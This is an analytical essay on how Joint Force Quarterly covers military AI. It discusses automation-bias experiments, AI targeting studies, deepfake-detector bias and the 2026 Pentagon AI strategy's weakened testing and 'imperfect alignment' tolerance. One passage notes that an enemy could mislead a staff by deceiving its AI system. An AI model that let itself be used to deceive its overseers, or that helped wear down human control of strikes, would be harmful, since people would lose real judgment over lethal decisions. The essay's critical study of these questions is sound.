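FakeFinder's flaw has a real basis. In 2021, IQT tested several deepfake detectors and found that one was six times more likely to label a genuine video fake if it showed an East Asian face than if it showed a white one. This bias matters even to an analyst with no interest in fairness. Suppose, hypothetically, that an agency checks 100 videos, ten of them fake, and the tool catches nine of the fakes.

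| Share of genuine videos the tool wrongly flags | False alarms among 90 genuine videos | Chance that a flagged video is really fake |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 percent | About 2 | 83 percent |
| 12 percent | About 11 | 45 percent |

The same warning from the tool would deserve a good deal of trust for one group of faces but would be wrong more often than right for another. An analyst who knows only the tool's average accuracy can't tell which warnings deserve that trust.

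Brennan and colleagues concluded that better training data can reduce such flaws but not eliminate them, so future leaders need practice in handling doubtful results. This conclusion is plausible, and the exercise was an easy way to find out what slows a team down. Pagano-Wallace noticed, for example, that the players lost time because they came from different seminars and didn't know one another.

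The article gives the impressions of two players from one session, without the number of participants or any measured results, so it doesn't show how often officers trust a faulty tool. The designers chose the tool's flaw and the crisis, and probably had a good idea of how the exercise would end. To find out whether it improves judgment, the college would have to test students who had played it and similar students who had not, and compare the results. The test would preferably come some months later and use a tool that was sometimes right, so that students couldn't do well just by distrusting every detector.

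### Redesigning the organization

Six months after the deepfake article, *Cognitive Warfare and Organizational Design* (2026) proposed using AI to reshape how military organizations make decisions. Four serving officers wrote it: Captain Michael Silver, a Navy helicopter pilot; Colonel Kellen Sick, an Air Force fighter pilot on the Joint Staff; and two majors. Cognitive warfare is the attempt to distort an opponent's judgment, for example by flooding a headquarters with false reports until its staff no longer know what to believe.

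Experience of command gives only limited support to this design recommendation. Officers who have worked in a slow or easily misled headquarters can describe the problem well, but showing that a redesigned headquarters decides better would require giving two staffs the same mixture of true and planted reports and counting how often each was fooled. The test would also need to include attacks on the AI itself, since an enemy could mislead a staff that routes its information through one system by deceiving that system.

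Kahn and colleagues offer some support for looking at the organization as well as the individual operator. They point out that if a military's standard procedures call for more trust in an algorithm than its accuracy warrants, the resulting mistakes come from senior leaders' choices, not an operator's bias. They suggest studying this through experiments on teams.

### Does the person still decide?

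All four proposals leave a person somewhere in the process, but whether that person really decides depends partly on how people treat a machine's advice. They can rely on it too much (automation bias) or reject good advice because it comes from a machine (algorithm aversion).

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues tested both on 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. The cadets saw pictures of aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to judge from the wings and tail whether each was friendly or hostile. After answering, they usually received advice, which was sometimes wrong, from an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from nine countries who had taken the same test in 2022.

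The cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 percent of the easier rounds, against 9 percent for the public. Those rounds include many in which the AI was right. For rounds in which it was wrong, Kahn and colleagues estimated the rate at 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the public, after adjusting for factors including age, sex and skill at the task. The adjustment for skill was important because the public had more reason to take advice, having scored 52 percent in practice rounds, barely better than guessing, compared with the cadets' 77 percent.

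Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of rounds, and conclude that such aversion was the more common error. The 45 percent figure is probably too high. They say they counted only rounds in which the AI contradicted the cadet's first answer, but their total of 516 is close to the number of all the easier rounds with AI advice that 236 cadets would have played. The total therefore seems to include rounds in which cadets had already given the right answer and had nothing to change.

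The lower rate of automation bias is encouraging, though it comes from students with nothing at stake. The students also formed their own view before they saw the AI's advice, and in the easier rounds they could check that advice by looking at the picture again. An officer in a headquarters may lack these advantages.

Another experiment came closer to the decision to approve a strike. Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a replica of a real AI targeting system and tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to their study's abstract, reprinted in *AI for Military Support* (Schneier 2026). Shereshevsky (2026) reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the system, especially if the expected collateral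 damage was high. More detailed information removed the difference. This is good evidence against the idea that soldiers simply defer to machines, but a person who trusts AI less than a colleague may still approve too many strikes based on information from either.

Shereshevsky himself worries more about the number of targets AI can produce. He imagines human analysts who produce a hundred targets in a year and an AI system that produces fifty in a day. An officer who spends ten minutes on each of the fifty would need more than eight hours, and a commander in a hurry will want it done faster.

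A person who sets limits in advance decides which cases the machine may handle and what it may do about them. That seems enough when the cases are alike and a mistake is easy to undo, as when a machine cuts a suspicious computer off from a network. It is not enough when the right answer depends on facts that change by the hour, as the value of a target often does. The commander is still responsible for setting the limits, but nobody has judged the particular attack.

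When a person approves a machine's conclusion under time pressure, the record may not show whether the approval was a real decision or a formality. To make a real decision, the person needs some evidence besides the machine's conclusion and enough time to examine it. West Point's cadets had both in the easier rounds. The deepfake team had good reason to doubt its tool and was free to hold back, but its analysts didn't have enough time to check the video. The faster loop that Weinbaum and Shanahan wanted could provide that time if commanders use the minutes they gain to check the target rather than to strike sooner.

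## Does the journal follow US defense policy or help to shape it?

Joint Force Quarterly mostly follows US defense policy. Its authors have tended to write about AI after the Pentagon had started working on it, and some of them had jobs carrying out the policy they described. But the journal's lead article in September 2026 criticized the defense secretary's AI strategy. There is little evidence that any of the journal's AI articles changed a policy.

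### Articles and policy decisions side by side

Five of the journal's AI articles came out within about a year of a related Pentagon decision:

| Article | Authors' work at the time | Nearest policy decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Thurnher, October 2012 | Army lawyer teaching at the Naval War College | First version of Directive 3000.09, 21 November 2012 |
| Hall, June 2017 | Working for the Joint Staff | Administrative changes to the directive, May 2017 |
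| Weinbaum and Shanahan, third quarter of 2018 | RAND researcher; general leading Project Maven | First defense AI strategy, 12 February 2019 |
| Ray and colleagues, 2020 | Army Reserve and Air National Guard officers | The same strategy, the year before |
| Silver and colleagues, 9 January 2026 | Serving officers, one of them on the Joint Staff | Hegseth's AI strategy, 9 January 2026 |

NDU Press (2026) posted the article by Silver and colleagues on the same day as Hegseth's strategy, but neither is likely to have influenced the other. JFQ publishes slowly, so the four officers must have finished their manuscript long before the strategy was public. Hegseth's staff are unlikely to have drawn on an article that came out that day.

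Directives take months to draft and clear, so officials had probably settled most of the 2012 text before Thurnher's article was published. He and the drafters were also working from the same law during the same public debate, and could have reached similar conclusions independently.

Hall openly supported the position the United States was developing for UN talks on autonomous weapons. The talks had begun in 2014, according to CNAS's *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021). He also asked the Pentagon to review its directive, but the 2012 text set a five-year limit, so some kind of review was due five months later anyway.

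Shanahan influenced policy more than any of the others, but through his jobs rather than his article. He was running Maven when the article appeared. The following February, the Department of Defense announced its AI strategy in *DOD Unveils Its Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2019), and Shanahan led the office responsible for carrying it out, the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, until he retired in 2020. A general in that position can change policy by talking to the deputy secretary. The article is a useful record of what worried the people in charge, but it's hard to see what the department would have done differently without it.

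Better evidence would be an unusual proposal that later appeared in policy. The nearest candidate is Ray and colleagues' proposal to add a cell of AI specialists to joint organizations. In the AI strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued on 9 January, Hegseth told every service chief and combatant commander to name an "AI Integration Lead" within 30 days. The two ideas are similar, but Hegseth asked for one lead rather than a cell, his order came six years after the proposal, and most large organizations that adopt a new technology put somebody in charge of it.

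### What Grossman and Goldman mean by analytic superiority

The journal's clearest challenge to current policy is *From Data to Victory*. Grossman and Goldman (2026) argue that militaries racing to deploy AI are in "the wrong race" and should compete instead for what they call analytic superiority. Emily Goldman is a strategist at the National Security Agency, which is part of the Department of War, and Robert Grossman directs a data science center at the University of Chicago.

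A military has analytic superiority if it collects data, builds models from it and uses those models better than its enemy, and can also stop the enemy from doing the same. "Model" here covers both the firing tables that gunners used in the American Civil War, which mathematicians calculated from test shots, and today's large language models. Grossman and Goldman had already set out the idea in the *Cyber Defense Review* in 2024, so they did not invent it to attack Hegseth's strategy.

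They divide the work into four parts, which they draw as the corners of an "analytic diamond". Their main example is Ukraine's drones. Russian jamming was cutting the radio link between drones and their operators, and Ukraine responded with software that follows a target in the drone's camera image, so that the drone can keep tracking it without the link. Applied to that case, the diamond looks roughly like this:

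| Corner | What it involves | In the drone example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strategy | Choosing the problems that most deserve the effort | Concentrating on jamming |
| Infrastructure | The computers and networks that hold data and run models | A computer small and cheap enough for a drone |
| Modeling | Building models from data | Software that finds the same object from one image to the next |
| Operations | Fitting the model into equipment, training and daily work | An operator who picks the target and then hands over to the software |

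Because the operator still picks the target, a drone used this way is closer to a semi-autonomous weapon than an autonomous one.

The example supports Grossman and Goldman's argument well in one respect. More expensive weapons have had this kind of tracking software since the 1970s, so Ukraine gained its advantage by putting an adequate model into cheap drones, not by inventing a more advanced one. But Grossman and Goldman rely on press reports and give no hit rates with and without the software.

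In 2025 Russia regained the advantage with drones controlled through a fiber-optic cable, which an enemy cannot jam. Grossman and Goldman count this as better analytic infrastructure, but the cable only carries an operator's commands and would work just as well without any data analysis. If every improvement in communications counts as analytics, the winning side will always turn out to have had analytic superiority, and the concept can't help predict who will win. The diamond is more useful as a checklist, because a team with an excellent model but no plan for training its users can see which corner is missing.

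### Is their criticism of the strategy fair?

At the end of the article, Grossman and Goldman apply the diamond to Hegseth's strategy. They credit him with addressing computing infrastructure and model development, and with supporting experiments. But they see no framework for moving models from experiments into regular use, so they expect many experiments to come to nothing. Their most serious complaint is that he has no analytic strategy. In their view, he treats AI as a race for the most powerful model and never works out which uses would bring the greatest advantage over an adversary.

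They are right about the enthusiasm for new models. Hegseth wrote that the military must have the "latest and greatest" models, wanted them in use within 30 days of public release, and made meeting that deadline a primary criterion for buying them. He also declared that "speed wins" and ordered monthly reports on how fast the main projects were deploying.

Their complaint about operations is too harsh, though. The Department of War's strategy set up seven projects, each under a single leader, and gave them six months to hold a first demonstration by the people who would use the results. In one project, elite units and technology companies try out new ways of fighting together. Another develops AI agents for decision support and battle management. Hegseth wanted feedback from operators "within days not years", and said that future funding should depend mainly on operational measures, namely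 how much people used a system and what it did for their missions.

He also gave the services 30 days to hand over catalogs of their data, and officials who refused a request for data had seven days to justify the refusal. The strategy was one of three memos the department issued that day, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). Another reorganized the Pentagon's main data system, Advana, around a new War Data Platform, according to *January 9 memoranda set new direction for innovation data and artificial intelligence* (2026). Grossman and Goldman judge the department only on the AI strategy.

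Other strategies also existed. The Department of the Air Force's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* draws partly on an older Defense Department strategy for data, analytics and AI, which it lists among its authorities. The acting Navy secretary approved another strategy two months before Grossman and Goldman's article appeared, according to the Department of the Navy's *Acting Secretary of the Navy Signs Strategy to Weaponize Data* (2026). Grossman and Goldman write that an analytic strategy can exist at any level, from a single command to the whole Defense Department.

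Their criticism holds up better on priorities. Hegseth did not rank his seven projects or connect them to a particular enemy or war plan. His AI office was to rank the department's other AI efforts "by speed and impact", which could favor an easy project over an important one. He also wrote little about weakening an adversary's AI, which is half of what analytic superiority means, although one of the projects covers fighting against AI-enabled forces and a classified annex may contain more.

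Hegseth gave one strategic reason for his approach, and Grossman and Goldman don't answer it. He wanted to invest where the United States is already strong, and he listed computing, model development, capital markets and two decades of operational data. A country that leads in frontier models (the most capable at any time) has good reason to build on that lead. The operational data is a less convincing example, since much of it comes from hunting insurgents and may not help much in a naval war with China. Grossman and Goldman call the shortage of good data on warfighting a fundamental limitation.

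The warning that the department may end up "racing toward AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can handle any intellectual task a person can) is overstated. Hegseth never mentions AGI in his memo. He wanted to buy the newest commercial models and get people to use them.

### When is a good-enough model good enough?

Grossman and Goldman claim that a working model in the field "always beats" a better one still in the laboratory. That is true for a commander who needs help immediately, but Hegseth's 30-day rule concerns models that companies have already released. Their claim doesn't settle his choice, which is between an older model in use and a newer one in use.

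If a company releases a better model every three months, a headquarters that takes a year to install each one will be four releases behind by the time it finishes. Installing each model within a month would keep the headquarters up to date, but its staff would have to learn a new set of weaknesses four times a year, and testers would have only weeks to find them. Grossman and Goldman could have said more about this drawback, because it is the best argument against the 30-day rule.

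The department bases its own argument on speed. Emil Michael, its research chief, said "speed defines victory in the AI era", as quoted in GovCIO Media & Research's *Hegseth Unveils 'Wartime Footing' for Military AI in Strategy Document*. A better argument for frontier models is that they can do jobs for which nobody has built a specialized model, and that a small difference in ability can decide a direct contest.

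Cybersecurity is an example of such a contest. Grossman and Goldman, citing a blog post from the security company Aisle, point out that smaller models found some of the same serious software flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model had found in the spring of 2026. But finding some of the flaws isn't very reassuring. If Mythos would find ten flaws in a military network and a smaller model finds seven, an enemy with a model as good as Mythos could still exploit the other three.

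Tracking a tank is different because a more capable model adds little once the software can follow the target reliably, and the largest models would not fit on a cheap drone anyway. So whether a model is good enough depends partly on whether the enemy is competing at the same task and can gain an advantage. Grossman and Goldman define superiority as an advantage over an adversary, so they should have been more cautious about calling a model "good enough".

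Progress in 2026 is also evidence against "always". AI models solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades, and developers had not released some of those models. A model in a laboratory can be worth more than thousands of copies of a weaker one in service if one discovery is enough, as it may be in codebreaking. Grossman and Goldman describe AI's improvement at proofs as the continuation of a decades-long process, which now looks like an understatement.

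They have a better example in DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose cheap and roughly competitive model surprised American firms in January 2025. Nvidia's shares fell 17 percent in a day. DeepSeek showed that a rival with fewer chips can catch up by a different route. But it built a model close to the frontier rather than making do with an old one, and Grossman and Goldman presume that it used American frontier models in training.

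The Pentagon therefore needs the newest models for some jobs and cheap, dependable ones for others. Hegseth's memo gives little guidance on how to decide which jobs need which.

### Citations and other traces of influence

The best-documented use of a JFQ article on AI is in law, where Schmitt (2013) lists Thurnher's article first among works on whether autonomous weapons are legal. Schmitt's paper, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, replied to Human Rights Watch, which had called for a ban on these weapons in November 2012. He argued that critics had confused weapons that are illegal in themselves, such as biological weapons, with lawful weapons used illegally, such as a rifle used to shoot a civilian. He thought some autonomous weapons might be unlawful, but that a ban on all of them would be premature.

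Schmitt's citation of Thurnher's article, in a Harvard journal that legal scholars read, is some evidence of influence. But Schmitt chaired the international law department at the Naval War College, where Thurnher taught, so he probably didn't need JFQ to learn Thurnher's views. The citation also shows only that Schmitt considered the article relevant. A citation in joint doctrine, or testimony from an official who had changed a draft after reading an article, would be much stronger evidence of influence on policy.

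Policy memos are a poor place to look for evidence of the journal's influence, because they don't normally cite journal articles. Hegseth's strategy refers to an executive order, the president's AI plan and earlier Pentagon instructions but to no journal articles, which doesn't prove that his staff read none.

Defense policy's influence on the journal is easy to find. Grossman and Goldman cite Directive 3000.09, Trump's June memorandum and two of Hegseth's memos, but none of their 52 notes refers to an earlier JFQ article. They discuss Project Maven but don't mention that its director had written about the same problems in JFQ eight years earlier. If JFQ's articles on AI don't influence one another much, they probably don't have a large effect on the Pentagon either.

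Elbridge Colby's career shows a more direct way for an idea to reach policy. In October 2022, when Colby was out of government, JFQ reviewed his book on how to defend against China (Zahnow 2022, *The Strategy of Denial*). "Denial defense" is now part of the national defense strategy because Colby became under secretary for policy. The review may have introduced the idea to some officers, but Colby had already helped to write the 2018 defense strategy and hardly depended on the journal for attention.

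### The editor and the room for dissent

Eliason had invited debate on AI well before Hegseth's strategy. In his column for issue 111, in October 2023, he described Henry Kissinger's call for international limits on AI and the view of Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, that an attacker with well-funded AI would beat the defender. Eliason questioned whether war could become that simple, wondered whether an AI arms race had begun years earlier, and asked readers for their views. The journal also lets its authors argue with one another. The same issue contains a letter from an NDU professor disputing what Goldman and two colleagues had written about deterrence in cyberspace.

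The journal also gives officials plenty of space, so NDU Press exaggerates when it says in the column for issue 113 that the journal "exists solely to give voice to you and your ideas". Issue 120 opens with Colby (2026), *The Logic of America's Defense Strategy*, a speech he gave at the National War College in May that the Department of War had already put on its website. Colby argues that the United States should aim to stop a nuclear-armed enemy from seizing an ally's key territory, at a cost in proportion to what Americans have at stake. He does not mention AI, although his post gives him a role in approving new autonomous weapons.

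Colby calls strategy "a framework, not a how-to guide" and asks officers to work out the practical side. He is inviting debate about how to carry out the policy, not whether it is right. In the next piece, Eliason goes further and asks readers where joint reform should go. He mentions proposals to cut the number of generals and the Pentagon's decision to dismantle the old JCIDS process.

He introduces Grossman and Goldman in one sentence, saying they make the case for "the effective use of data analysis", and leaves out their criticism of Hegseth. The omission may mean nothing, since he gives most articles only a sentence or two. The editors put the piece first among the issue's main articles and printed its title on the cover. So a department employee was able to criticize the secretary's strategy by name, get the article through the Pentagon's clearance office and see it published in the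 Chairman's journal eight months after the strategy came out.

However, the criticism is about how to win, and such arguments are fairly common in military journals. A few days earlier, *From the Editor in Chief* (2026) in the Army War College's journal, Parameters, made the related argument that the military should worry less about the reliability of AI models and more about how well people and machines work together.

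Grossman and Goldman do not discuss the parts of the strategy most relevant to human control. Hegseth wrote that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh the risks of "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that doesn't reliably do what people intend. He listed testing and certification among the areas where the department must remove "blockers", and he created a board that can waive requirements not set by law. The human-judgment standard in Directive 3000.09 is policy rather than law. The directive has its own waiver procedure, but Hegseth did not say whether the new board could waive its requirements.

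Grossman and Goldman mention the directive in one sentence, which covers its safeguards and yearly updates. Elsewhere they write that an Israeli intelligence unit seems to have reduced the human confirmation needed for strikes in Gaza. They present this as a hint of AI's military value and don't ask how many more of the strikes hit the wrong people.
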